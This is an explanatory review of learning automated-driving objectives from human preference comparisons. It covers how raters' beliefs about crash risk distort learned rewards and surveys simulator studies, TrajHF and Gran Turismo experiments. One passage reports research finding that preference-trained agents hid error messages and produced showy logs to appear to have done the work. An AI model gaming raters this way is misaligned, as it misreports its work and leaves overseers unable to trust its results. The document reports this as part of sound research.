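The accounts make very different predictions for a comparison between crash-free clips at one second and two seconds. The table assumes that the formula for p(h) describes the real car and that a perfect driver would crash a tenth as often.

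| What the rater judges | Share choosing the 1-second gap |
|---|---|
| The outcome in the clip | 73% |
| The choice, given perfect driving afterwards | 66% |
| The choice, given the car as it really drives | 8% |
| The choice, given a car that crashes twice as often | Under 1% |

A rater can therefore know the roads well and still mislead the learner, in either direction, by misjudging the car.

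### The cliff road and the bound on lost performance

Dandekar and colleagues illustrate this with a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road well away from it. The cliff road is better if the trained car can follow it exactly and drives perfectly afterwards, but a car that copies the route imperfectly or makes mistakes later may go over the edge. A rater who wrongly expects perfect driving will choose the cliff road, which may cause a catastrophe. A rater who underestimates a capable car will choose the longer road unnecessarily.

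They reduce the problem to a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a risky one in which the car either wins or loses. A win and a loss have equal and opposite values, say 1 and −1, so the risky option is worth taking only if the car loses less than half the time. A rater who expects the car to lose 30% of the time values the risky option at 0.4 and chooses it. If the trained car actually loses 60% of the time, the option is worth −0.2.

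Their theorem limits the damage. Let δ be the error in the rater's valuation of one action in one situation, compared with the beliefs that would produce the best trained policy. Let γ be the discount factor, the weight that each step gets relative to the one before. Then

performance with the mistaken rater ≥ best achievable performance − δ/(1 − γ)

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the total weight of all steps, so the bound describes a car that faces the misjudged situation at every step. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.2 could lead to a loss of up to 20 units. A more precise version weights each error by how often the car meets the situation. An error of 0.2 in a situation that takes up 30% of the (discounted) driving then leads to a loss of at most 6 units, and an error of 2 in one that takes up 0.1% leads to a loss of at most 0.2. Misjudging ordinary car-following could therefore do more harm than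 a much larger mistake about a rare event.

The proof requires single-step clips, noiseless answers and a policy that satisfies every preference. Unlike a neural network, the policy must also store each situation separately, so that a mistake in one cannot spread to others. For noisy raters, Dandekar and colleagues derive a looser bound, in which a mistaken belief makes the wrong action more likely but not certain.

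The extension of the theorem to several errors uses only the largest one. This seems to require that the rater misjudge at most one action in each situation. Suppose hanging back is truly worth 1 and close following 0. A rater who values them at 0.4 and 0.5 has made errors of 0.6 and 0.5, but acting on this rater's preference loses a full unit of value each time, more than the largest error. Drivers who overrate close following may well underrate hanging back too, so it would be safer to double the bound.

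Dandekar and colleagues also trained agents on simulated comparisons in a 7 × 7 grid with two cliff squares. A fixed share of each agent's moves was random, and the simulated rater could assume the wrong share. The table gives the average return.

| Random moves the rater assumed | Agent with 0% random | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
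| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief gave the best result for three of the four agents. For the agent with 10% random moves, assuming perfection worked better. Distrusting the perfect agent cut its return by more than half, while assuming perfection lowered the clumsiest agent's return by only about one point. The sizes of these losses depend on the penalties chosen for the grid, but they show that too much caution can lower the return more than too much trust.

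The ideal belief is hard to apply because it is about how well the car will drive after training, which nobody knows when the raters answer. Dandekar and colleagues treat it as a theoretical reference point and don't propose to compute it, but their experiment found that showing human raters different videos of the car changed their choices.

### Goals mixed with beliefs

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) look for a way to learn what raters want even when their beliefs are wrong. In their example, a robot on a grid should reach some treasure quickly. One clip shows it moving left to the edge, and another shows it taking two steps towards the treasure. A rater who wrongly believes that the grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, prefers the first clip. If the learning algorithm is built on the correct grid and on the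 assumption that the rater knows the grid doesn't wrap, it infers that the rater likes the left edge.

They propose scoring each clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward earned in the clip plus V, the rater's estimate of what will follow from where the clip ends. The learner fits both parts, so the false belief about the edge goes into V and the reward for reaching the treasure stays correct. They prove that the method recovers the rater's goals however wrong V is, provided that raters choose between clips by bootstrapped return. In a simulation on a 5 × 5 grid, two raters with the same goal but different beliefs led to the same reward function, though the learner needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to estimate it well. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same square, because V then cancels out.

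Crash-free driving clips never show the reward for a crash, so the penalty for crashing enters only through V, where it is again the product of a belief and a value. Showing crashes wouldn't easily fix this, since nearly everyone would prefer any clip without one, and such one-sided answers can't distinguish a penalty of 10,000 from one of 20,000. A developer could instead ask raters to choose between a stated 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash and arriving one second later. If raters split evenly and take the stated odds at face value, their penalty for a crash is 10,000 units. Combining this penalty with the headway comparisons would give α.

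The method also fails if people judge clips by regret and are wrong about how the world works. Marklund and Van Roy find that none of the three learners they consider recovers the right goals in this case. But they also prove that false beliefs only about the driver can be harmless, which seems to conflict with the cliff road example.

Whether the learner corrects a rater's mistaken belief depends on how it uses the preferences. In the fork example, the rater who imagines a 30% chance of losing gives the risky option 0.4. At the fork itself, the same rater scores winning at 0.6 and losing at −1.4, relative to the 0.4 expected. If the real car loses 60% of the time, the scores at the fork average −0.6, and adding the earlier 0.4 gives −0.2, which is the true value. A learner that collects comparisons at both points and adds up the scores over the whole drive corrects the mistake, while one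 that only follows the first preference does not. A false belief about the chance of a crash at a given headway is about the road rather than the driver, so adding up the scores does not correct it.

Mixing goals with expectations can also make a car too cautious. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe an agent that must pass through an undesirable state to reach a very rewarding one, then wait a long time before it can try again. If the learned reward for the undesirable state is even a twentieth of that for the rewarding one, the agent stays in the undesirable state forever and does as badly as possible. They prove that ordinary reward learning can produce this failure even when the rater's expectations are correct. In driving, raters might favor slowing down near a junction because they expect it to prevent a crash, but a car rewarded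 for the slowing itself could crawl.

### How far errors spread

In the headway example, a small error in belief causes a small error in the learned crash cost, but this is not guaranteed in general. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that when a learner infers rewards from demonstrations, the inferred reward can be very wrong even if the person's behaviour is arbitrarily close to the learner's model of it. However, their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to occur naturally.

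They also prove a reassuring result under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for something increases, an action that has lost favour must not become popular again. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most

(2/m) × D

where m measures how strongly the condition holds and D is the average divergence between the person's real behaviour and the learner's model of it. If the person has false beliefs about what follows each action, D is at most

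2|A|R_max Δ/(1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward or penalty, and Δ is the largest error in the believed probabilities.

This bound is too loose to be useful for rare disasters, because R_max is enormous in those cases. For a choice between one and two seconds of headway, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, Δ is only about 0.0007, but the bound on D is about 290,000. The actual divergence for that choice is about 1.1.

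Their experiments are more encouraging. In small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction, and the reward error grew less than proportionally with the error in the learner's model of them. The researchers also collected demonstrations of a lunar-landing game from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The inferred reward became more accurate as the learner's model came closer to how these people played.

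Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic, and object to measuring error by the distance between reward parameters. A reward of 0.001 for safe driving and one of −0.001 are very close, but they rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead compare rewards by how they rank policies, and conclude that very mild errors in the model of the person can lead to very large errors in the reward. They also criticize Hong and colleagues for leaving open whether log-concavity usually holds. The theorems in both papers mostly describe what could happen, and neither paper establishes how large the errors would be for real drivers. The headway example suggests that a simple scaling of risk is one of the milder cases.

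Raters can also be wrong about what a clip shows. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers raters who see only part of what happened and fill in the rest from their beliefs. Suppose a car passes a parked van with a child behind it, and the clip looks the same whether or not the car's sensors noticed the child. Raters think there is a 90% chance that the sensors did. If their average score for the clip, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.8, they might value noticing the child at 1 and missing the child at −1. But the score would be the same if they valued noticing at 0.5 and missing at 3.5, so no comparison of such clips can show that raters want the car to notice children.

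When comparisons leave no ambiguity of this kind, Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the learner's model of the raters' beliefs cause only small errors in the learned reward. They also tested a software-installing agent in four simulated cases. Ordinary training led to the wrong action in all four, while a learner given the raters' beliefs chose correctly in three. The ordinary agents sometimes hid error messages and sometimes produced long logs to show that they had done the work. An automated car might similarly learn to take risks that don't show in a clip, or to brake needlessly to show raters that it has detected a pedestrian.

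The learner can also be wrong about the hidden state of the world. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows that these errors add a term to the error in the reward, separate from the error caused by limited data.

### Biases that a learner can model

A learner given a rater's bias can correct for it, and the biased answers may even be more useful than accurate ones. Suppose a developer wants to know whether raters assign a crash a penalty of 10,000 or 20,000 units, and asks them to compare headways of 0.5 and 1 second. Accurate raters choose the longer gap more than 99% of the time with either penalty. Raters who perceive a tenth of the risk (α = 0.1) choose it 55% of the time if the penalty is 10,000 and 71% if it is 20,000, so a learner given α can easily distinguish the two penalties.

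Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found this effect with simulated people. In one test, the learner had to infer which of four reward settings a merging driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so watching them gave the learner almost no information (0.004 of a possible 1.39 units). Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and watching them gave the learner 0.70 units.

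The benefit depends on modelling the bias correctly. When the learner treated biased people as just noisy, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength often did better than one that assumed noise. For headways, this suggests that a rough estimate of α would be better than assuming raters know the true risk, as long as the estimate is on the correct side of 1.

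Such an estimate has to come from something other than the choices that reveal what raters value. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner cannot work out both a person's values and how the person makes choices from one dataset merely by preferring the simplest explanation. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, get round this by first giving people tasks with known goals:

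1. People perform several tasks, and the learner knows what counts as success in each.
2. The learner looks for a set of beliefs about how the world works under which their actions would have been close to the best possible.
3. It then keeps those beliefs fixed and infers what people want in new tasks.

Several tasks are necessary because almost any behaviour in a single task makes sense if the person believes that every action leads to the goal. Reddy and colleagues tested the first two steps with 12 people playing the lunar-landing game with nine landing sites. The players acted as though the game ran more slowly than it did. They landed successfully much more often when software used this finding to convert their commands into the moves they seemed to intend. This is indirect evidence that the inferred beliefs were right, since nobody could observe the players' actual beliefs. The researchers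 tested the third step only in simulation, where it recovered accurate rewards from misguided behaviour.

A driving version could award raters known points for saving time and deduct 10,000 for a crash. If 34% of them chose two seconds over one, the learner could calculate that α = 0.1. It would need separate tasks for following, merging and fog, because people may misjudge each differently. Raters' beliefs may also change as they work. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves that the behaviour of a broad class of people who are still learning reveals only which action they prefer in each situation, not how strongly they prefer it.

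### Raters who give rare crashes too much weight

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, model probability weighting with prospect theory, in which people also feel losses more strongly than gains. A probability p counts as

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^g)

The standard setting uses g = 0.61, which makes a 2% chance of a collision count as about 10%, and multiplies losses by 2.25. A second, more extreme setting uses g = 0.50 and multiplies losses by 3.

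They simulated a robot moving among pedestrians and ran 50 rollouts of each possible action to see how often it led to a collision or other outcomes. Simulated raters then compared actions. One learner assumed that raters weigh outcomes by their true probabilities, and another estimated the raters' distortions along with the reward. With distorted raters, the learner that modelled the distortion chose clearly better actions in new scenes. With undistorted raters, the simpler learner did better because it had less to estimate. The results, averaged over five random seeds, show that the method works if people choose as prospect theory predicts. No human raters took part, so the experiment did not test whether people choose this way.

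This bias makes the learner more cautious. If a rater treats a 2% risk as 10%, a learner that doesn't model the distortion will learn a collision penalty about five times its true value. In the headway example, this lengthens the gap by 0.80 seconds. Tung and colleagues judge a learner by the choices the rater would have made, so they treat the extra weight on risk as something to respect. A developer who considered the extra weight a mistake would want to keep the learned reward and apply the true probabilities.

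Fifty rollouts can't represent real crash risks, because the smallest probability above zero they can show is 2%. A 1 in 5,000 collision would appear in only about 1 in 100 sets of 50 rollouts. The weighting formula also gives implausible results at such low probabilities. In the headway example, the formula at its standard setting implies that people want a gap of about 12 seconds, even without the extra weight on losses. The drivers on Israeli and Belgian roads kept far shorter gaps, so either they did not know the odds or they do not weigh them this way.

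## Experiments in which people judge automated driving

Tung and colleagues used simulated raters. Real people judging an automated car have to decide how far to trust it, and they may be riding in it or watching it on a screen. These circumstances change their preferences, more often towards caution than risk.

### Riding in one's own style

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested whether people want an automated car to drive as they do. Fifteen students drove a simulator along a 9.6-mile track, and on another day rode through parts of it as passengers. The car drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and the passenger's own.

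The researchers did not tell participants that one of the styles was their own. They also changed the scenery and the other cars, shuffled the tasks and smoothed the steering, because people in pilot runs had recognised their own driving from the simulator's quirks. The four tasks were two sets of lane changes on an expressway and two turns at junctions. After riding through a task in every style, participants rated each style from 1 to 7 for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers scored how defensive each style was by averaging standardised measures such as headway and turning speed.

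Overall, people preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = .012). The style they thought was their own correlated at .86 with the style they preferred, but at only .40 with how they had actually driven. Depending on the task, 46 to 67% of participants failed to identify their own driving. One participant, riding in a car that drove in their own style, complained that it "gave a lot of room", more than they would have left.

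This is a good reason to learn from comparisons rather than demonstrations. A developer who copied these students' driving would have built cars that were on average more aggressive than the students wanted. Asking the students to demonstrate the style they wanted might not have helped, since many of them did not know how they drove. To make a comparison, people only have to recognise what they like when they experience it.

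The correlation of .86 is harder to interpret because people may want a car that drives as they think they do, or they may assume that the style they liked is their own. The second explanation would fit drivers' flattering views of their own skill.

The p-value also makes the evidence for the main result look stronger than it is. The test treated about 60 choices from 15 people as independent. The effect was also significant in only two of the four tasks. In the first task, the "defensive" car was less defensive than the average participant, so people who chose it counted as wanting a more aggressive ride. Still, the small set of styles probably did not create the overall result, because random choices would have been slightly more aggressive on average than the participants' own driving.

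The simulator did not move, so nobody felt the braking or the turns. Basu and colleagues also note that they learned only which of a few driving styles people liked best, not the style people wanted. A preference for more defensive driving reduces the risk of learning from people who follow too closely, but perhaps not by enough. For example, someone who normally keeps a headway of 0.7 seconds and asks the car for 1.0 still wants a short gap.

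### Later studies of driving style

A later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), is consistent with much of this. Only some participants preferred a style like their own, and most preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic. *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing* also found that drivers preferred a system whose lane changes were quite unlike their own, but they may have liked it because it spared them from having to intervene.

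*Holistic Vehicle Instrumentation for Assessing Driver Driving Styles* describes the closest thing to a road test, an experiment that Yusof and colleagues ran in an instrumented car. A questionnaire classified drivers as assertive or defensive, and the drivers then experienced three imitations of automated driving that differed in acceleration. The defensive style was the favourite, though preferences varied with the drivers' own style. Participants in a real car presumably felt the accelerations that Basu's simulator left out, so the result is useful support.

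Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, asked 103 French-speaking drivers to imagine trips on different roads, in clear weather or heavy rain, and in light or heavy traffic. For each trip, participants said how fast they would drive and how fast they would want a car to go if it drove itself but could ask them to take over. They wanted the car to go about 3 km/h slower than they would. On motorways, the average was 114 km/h for the automated car and 118 km/h for their own driving. With a reaction time of 1.2 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the lower speed shortens the stopping distance from 116 to 110 metres.

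The size of the difference depended on how much people trusted automated cars, on a scale from 1 to 5:

preferred speed − own speed = −9.83 + 2.01 × trust (in km/h)

People with the lowest trust wanted the car to drive almost 8 km/h slower than they would drive themselves. Those with the highest trust wanted about the same speed as their own, although Delmas and colleagues had expected them to want a faster car. Trust explained only about 15% of the variation, and people may choose differently in a moving car than in a written story.

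Some studies do not find a preference for caution. Delmas and colleagues cite several in which people preferred their own driving style in most situations, including one that compared it with artificial alternatives. They also cite a study in which older people preferred a style faster than their own, which had slowed with age. People who drive slowly because their eyesight or reactions have declined may not want an automated car to be as cautious.

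### Passengers, drivers and people at a screen

People may want a more careful car partly because they have no control over it as passengers. Horswill and McKenna (1999), in *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*, showed road videos to 96 drivers and asked half to imagine driving and half to imagine being passengers. Those who imagined driving chose to go 10.0 km/h faster than the car in the video, and those who imagined being passengers chose to go 6.3 km/h faster. This 3.7 km/h difference is close to the one Delmas and colleagues found with a different method.

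However, the two groups did not differ significantly in the following distance they chose, the gaps they would accept or their willingness to overtake. With only 48 people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference, but the result gives little reason to expect that a rater who imagines being a passenger will ask for a longer gap. In a follow-up study, *The influence of desire for control on drivers' risk-taking behaviour*, Hammond and Horswill found that drivers who like to be in control intended to drive faster and would pull out into smaller gaps. An objective learned from a panel with many such people could therefore allow too much risk.

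An experiment on a test track suggests the opposite. In *Assessment of Speed Choice During High Speed Horizontal Curves*, Dow, Brennan and Parkinson (2018) drove participants round two bends in the passenger seat of a van. At first, the driver held a fixed speed and participants pressed a brake pedal if they wanted to slow down. Later, participants looked for the highest speed that felt comfortable, controlling the van's speed with gaming pedals that sent beeps to the driver's earpiece.

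On the tighter bend, 18 of 25 participants accepted a speed when the driver chose it but picked a slower one when they were in control. Dow and colleagues suggest that people are more careful when they feel responsible, and warn that people may treat a computer as a trusted driver. The analysis left out three people who held the accelerator down for a whole trial, but even if all three had chosen to go faster, 18 of 28 would have chosen a slower speed.

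The two results may be compatible, because passengers can tolerate a speed they would not choose. A passenger who would prefer 65 km/h may not bother to object to 70. If developers train a car on passengers' interventions, such as pressing the brake or taking over, and count every trip without one as approval, the car will probably learn to drive faster than its passengers would choose if asked.

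Raters who watch clips have even less control than passengers, and they seem to see more danger. In *The role of control in risk perception on rural roads*, Starkey and Charlton (2020) had 13 people drive a 180 km route in New Zealand, 10 ride it with a research assistant driving, and 14 watch videos of it. All rated how unsafe they felt at the same 13 places. Viewers gave the highest ratings, followed by passengers and then drivers.

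This extra fear may not cancel out in comparisons, because it appeared mainly on straight roads with a clear view. Drivers and passengers rated these roads as safer than narrow, winding ones, while viewers rated both about equally. Preference feedback from clips may therefore make a car too cautious on easy roads. However, each group was small, and the drivers could lower their own risk by slowing down.

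### What raters believe about the car

The belief-based model of Dandekar and colleagues assumes that raters judge a clip by how they expect the car to drive. The team also tested whether changing that expectation changes people's preferences. They randomly assigned 259 people to three groups. The first group watched a simulated car obey the law, avoid obstacles and overtake a slower car. The second watched a car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. Both groups then wrote down which skills the car should learn. The third group saw no video.

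Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, the two cars followed the same route for the same length of time, but one saved time in a way that could go wrong if the car made a mistake. In one pair, a car stayed behind a slow vehicle in the first clip and overtook it in the second.

After removing people who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, Dandekar and colleagues had 46 people in each group. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more strongly than those who had seen good driving (p = .015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash will have the more cautious average about 66% of the time, ignoring ties. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others, so it is unclear what people assume about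 a car by default.

The researchers discarded nearly half of the participants and then analysed only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. Seeing a crash could affect people's confidence, so this filter may have kept different kinds of answers in each group. The crash video may also have reminded people of the dangers of driving in general. However, in their answers about skills, people who saw the crash wrote more negatively about that particular car, which is some evidence against this explanation.

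If people's preferences between the same clips change after they watch a single video, the score that a reward model learns for overtaking depends partly on how well people think the car drives, not just on what they want. A company whose advertising makes its cars look flawless could collect preferences for bolder driving than a company whose crash was just in the news, even if their cars are equally good. Combining answers from before and after such a crash would average preferences based on different beliefs about the car.

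Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of the car's current driving, and warn that hiding its failures would manipulate them. This should work for common faults such as drifting in the lane, but it won't work for rare crashes. If a car crashes once in 100,000 trips, a representative video will almost always show a faultless trip, much like the video that made people bolder. Deliberately showing a crash would make the car look far worse than it is. Raters would need the crash rate as a number, and it is unclear whether they would know how to use it.

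### Agreement with a safety-first ranking

People are much more consistent when a clip shows a violation. In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026) showed 21 people pairs of paths on a map seen from above, then compared their choices with those of a simple script. The script ranks paths first by whether they hit something or cross a walkway, then by how close they end to the target, and finally by length.

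| What separates the two paths | Votes that match the script |
|---|---|
| One hits a vehicle | 21 of 21 |
| One drives over a walkway | 21 of 21 |
| One hits a pedestrian | 20 of 21 |
| One hits a cyclist | 13 of 20 |
| One is shorter, both reach the target | 19 of 21 |
| One stops short of the target | 15 of 21 |
| One ends nearer the target, neither reaches it | 15 of 21 |

Overall, 124 of 146 votes (85%) matched. Some people who disagreed about the target may have preferred a straight path to one with a lane change, a reasonable preference that has little to do with safety.

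The votes on the cyclist are more worrying. Pohl and colleagues think the seven people who chose that collision probably didn't see the cyclist, who was hard to see in the simplified picture. A reward model would still learn from their votes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 13 to 7 split corresponds to a difference in score of 0.6, while the 20 to 1 split over the pedestrian corresponds to 3.0. The car would learn that hitting a cyclist is about a fifth as bad as hitting a pedestrian, and would take too much risk around cyclists. The exact ratio is unreliable with so few votes, but the example shows how a badly drawn clip can create a shared bias.

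The high agreement is also weak evidence of how people weigh safety against progress. A script that put reaching the target ahead of avoiding collisions would have matched the same 124 votes, because the two goals never conflicted. Safety conflicted with path length twice, when the safe path was longer than the one over the walkway or into the pedestrian, and 41 of 42 votes went to the safe path. But those raters could see the harm happen, so they didn't have to estimate its probability, as they would to judge a 20-metre gap on a motorway.

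### Checking lay judgements against measured danger

No experiment appears to have checked lay comparisons of automated driving against measured crash risk. Researchers who learn objectives from comparisons usually assume that people know what they are choosing. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), for example, a person chooses which of two actions a simulated car should take on a crowded motorway. Myers et al. assume that the person knows, apart from random error, how well each action will turn out in the long run. He et al. collected ratings from 200 to 300 people for each of their motorway events, but had no crash probabilities to compare them with.

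The nearest evidence is about how people judge the risk of roads. In *What's the Risk?* (2014), Charlton, Starkey and colleagues showed 69 people about 45 km of rural driving in a simulator and asked them to turn a thumbwheel to show how unsafe they felt. The researchers compared the ratings at 77 places with a score that road engineers calculate from 13 design features, such as lane width and roadside hazards. The correlation was only .08, but it rose to .77 when the 20 intersections were excluded.

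Compared with the engineers' score, people underrated the risk from intersections, narrow shoulders, and ditches and poles close to the road, and overrated the risk from curves, narrow lanes and wire-rope barriers. A car trained on their judgements might therefore take too much risk at intersections and be too cautious on curves. But the researchers chose footage with little other traffic, and the score describes the danger over many vehicles, so people may have been right that an empty intersection was safe at that moment. The score is also calculated with a formula and is not a count of crashes.

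Charlton and colleagues also describe an older study by Watts and Quimby (1980) that did use crash records. Sixty drivers rated places along a 16-mile rural route, and their ratings correlated at .37 with a measure of risk based on past crashes and the drivers' speeds. The five places the drivers rated most dangerous had no recorded crashes. Fear may have prevented crashes there by making people slow down, so the ratings were not necessarily exaggerated. An automated car that learned from the crash record alone might speed up at those places.

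A proper test would need the crash risk of each clip, whether or not anyone reacts to it by slowing down. A simulator could provide this:

1. Researchers create pairs of clips and run each situation on past the end of the clip many times, varying how other road users behave. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, a million runs produce about 100 crashes, which is enough to estimate it to within about 20%.
2. Some pairs contain danger that is easy to miss, such as close following at equal speeds. Others contain harmless driving that looks alarming, such as a quick merge. The riskier clip always saves a known amount of time.
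3. One group says which clip it prefers. A second group does the same after learning the crash probabilities.
4. A third group says how likely it thinks a crash is in each clip.

All three groups should receive the same information about how well the car drives, because Dandekar and colleagues showed that this information affects people's answers. Some participants should also experience the situations in a moving simulator, to show how much of any error comes from watching a screen.

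Asking the third group which clip is more dangerous would not be enough, because the answers would show only the order of the risks and not their size. Such questions are easy to ask. *Which cycling environment appears safer?* (2024) collected 7,281 comparisons by asking people which of two street scenes looked safer for cycling.

A bet like the one Benoît and colleagues used for quizzes could reveal more about how risky people think a clip is. Participants would choose between winning $10 if at least one crash occurs in 10,000 runs of the clip and having a 50% chance of winning $10. If the true risk is 1 in 5,000 per run, there is an 86% chance of at least one crash, so a well-informed person bets on the clip. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 in 50,000 expects only an 18% chance of a crash and chooses the 50% chance instead. Repeating the choice with different numbers of runs would narrow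 down each person's estimate of the risk.

Together with the first two groups' choices, the bets would help separate false beliefs from risk tolerance. The experiment would need many people only if their errors in judging risk were small. In the earlier headway example, people who perceive half the true risk choose a 2-second gap over a 1-second gap 68% of the time, while people who perceive the risk accurately do so 92% of the time. About 40 people in each of the first two groups would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If people perceived 80% of the true risk, each group would need about 350 people for the same chance.

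The simulated crash rates would also have to match those in real traffic. If simulated drivers never looked away from the road, for example, short gaps would cause too few crashes, and people with a realistic fear of short gaps would seem too cautious. Researchers could check this by comparing the simulator's reaction times, braking and near-crash rates with records such as those of the 100-Car Study.

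## Driving systems trained or scored on human preferences

Developers already use human preferences to train and score driving systems. Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, and its academic partners have tuned a driving model to match a style that their annotators call aggressive. Sony AI has trained racing agents on experts' rankings, and Waymo has published a dataset in which trained raters score possible paths. None of these projects compared human judgements with crash rates on real roads, so they show how preferences change a trained system's driving but not how dangerous that driving is.

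### From takeovers to training clips

Li Auto's system, TrajHF, plans a car's path for the next four seconds. It first learns to imitate human driving from up to 488,000 recorded clips. Li and colleagues then tune it towards a chosen driving style.

Most driving reveals little about style, so the researchers needed scenes in which one driver would behave differently from another. Choosing them by hand was inefficient. They turned instead to takeovers, the moments when a person takes control back from the automated system, and built the dataset from them in four steps:

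1. The researchers sort takeovers into six classes, such as "too conservative" and "too aggressive". Those that concern style show which situations matter, for example overtaking by way of the opposite lane.
2. Rules or trained models find more scenes of the same kind in a large collection of driving data.
3. Further rules pick out the key frames, where the driver begins to change speed or direction.
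4. People inspect random samples and can revise the definitions of the scenes.

This produced 4,489 clips of aggressive driving, of which 3,835 went into training.

A driver who takes over is trying to get somewhere, unlike a rater at a desk, but arriving safely teaches the driver little about the risk. The researchers also tuned the model only towards more aggressive driving, not towards more cautious driving.

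### A reward for staying close to a human path

In each training clip, the path that the human driver took serves as the target. The model proposes eight paths, and each one earns a reward:

reward = −½ × (average distance from the human path) − ½ × (distance between the two end points)

The distances are slightly smoothed. Paths that score above the average of the eight become more likely, and a second training term keeps the model near its original behaviour.

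The method has no reward model and no Bradley–Terry formula, so human preferences enter mainly through the choice of clips. Suppose a driver in one clip passed a cyclist at a distance of 0.8 metres. A proposed path that leaves 0.8 metres gets a higher reward than an otherwise identical path that leaves 1.5 metres, because the reward formula has no term for collisions or time to collision. The model therefore learns any mistake the driver made in judging the gap.

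A separate filter rejects unsuitable paths before the car uses one, and it may catch the worst of these. But tuning also made the proposed paths more alike. On the aggressive test clips, the researchers' diversity measure fell from 0.36 to 0.26, which probably leaves the filter fewer cautious paths to choose from.

Five professional style annotators compared the tuned and untuned models on 199 clips, without knowing which model produced each path. They judged the tuned model at least as good at matching the aggressive style in 75% of scenes, compared with 65% for a model tuned on the same clips by ordinary supervised learning. Both percentages count ties, so a model unchanged by tuning would have scored 100%. The annotators preferred the untuned model in a quarter of the scenes, even though the researchers had picked clips in which its style was clearly wrong.

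The annotators judged only style, so their answers don't measure crash risk. In one scene, the untuned model stayed behind vulnerable road users, while the tuned one passed them by moving into the opposite lane, which had another vehicle in it. In a second scene, the tuned model passed a vulnerable road user much faster than the untuned one did. These manoeuvres may have been reasonable, but nobody estimated how often they would end in a crash.

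Li and colleagues report a score on NAVSIM, a benchmark that combines measures of collisions, progress and comfort over a few seconds of recorded traffic. Their model scored 94.0, close to the 94.8 that *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists for human drivers. Li and colleagues cite their score as evidence that their approach respects safety constraints. But they trained that model without Li Auto's data, so its score cannot show whether tuning for aggression made the car less safe.

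High NAVSIM scores have also become weaker evidence of safe driving. *DriveZero* (2026) reports the first above-human score for a model that plans directly from camera images. But *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes a planner that scores nearly as well as the best models without any camera images of the current scene. It relies on images from earlier drives through the same places and on the car's initial motion, so it could not detect a child who had just stepped into the road.

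### Opposite labels in a racing game

Muslimani and colleagues at Sony AI worked with Gran Turismo 7, a racing game with realistic car physics. The agent starts in last place and chases 19 opponents for three laps. The researchers collected 79 races driven in a range of styles and grouped them by car. Domain experts watched videos of the races and ranked each group from most aggressive to most timid. The researchers describe the styles in terms of collisions, overtaking and leaving the track, but the experts saw no figures for these. The rankings gave 118 pairs, which the researchers apparently used for both the aggressive and the timid style, counting the more aggressive race as better for the first and the more timid race as better for the second.

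The reward is a weighted sum of terms for progress along the track, overtaking and collisions, among others. The researchers fixed the other weights and learned only those for overtaking and collisions. They used the standard Bradley–Terry penalty and also a new one of their own:

| Labels and method | Weight on overtaking | Penalty weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Default, set by hand | 0.5 | 0.5 |
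| Aggressive, new method | 2.7 | near 0 |
| Aggressive, standard method | 1.4 | 0 |
| Timid, new method | 0 | 2.4 |
| Timid, standard method | 0 | 0.8 |

With the new method, one set of labels reduced the penalty for hitting other cars almost to zero, while the other raised it to nearly five times the default, even though the game and the algorithm were the same. Two developers who follow the same procedure could therefore produce very different cars if one recruits raters who like assertive driving and the other recruits nervous passengers.

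The experts who labelled the aggressive races may still have thought collisions were harmful. Bold races tend to contain both more overtaking and more contact, so comparisons that favour bold races provide little evidence for a penalty on contact. The researchers also kept both weights from falling below zero. The standard method's collision weight reached exactly zero in all six aggressive runs, so without that limit the method might have learned to reward collisions.

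The figure of 2.4 for timid driving is less reliable. The learned aggressive reward agreed with its labels at 0.77 on a scale from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), but the timid one scored −0.27. Assuming no ties, the timid reward ranked only about 37% of the pairs as the experts did. One likely reason is that the reward for progress was fixed and the overtaking weight could not go below zero, so the model could not represent a preference for slow driving well.

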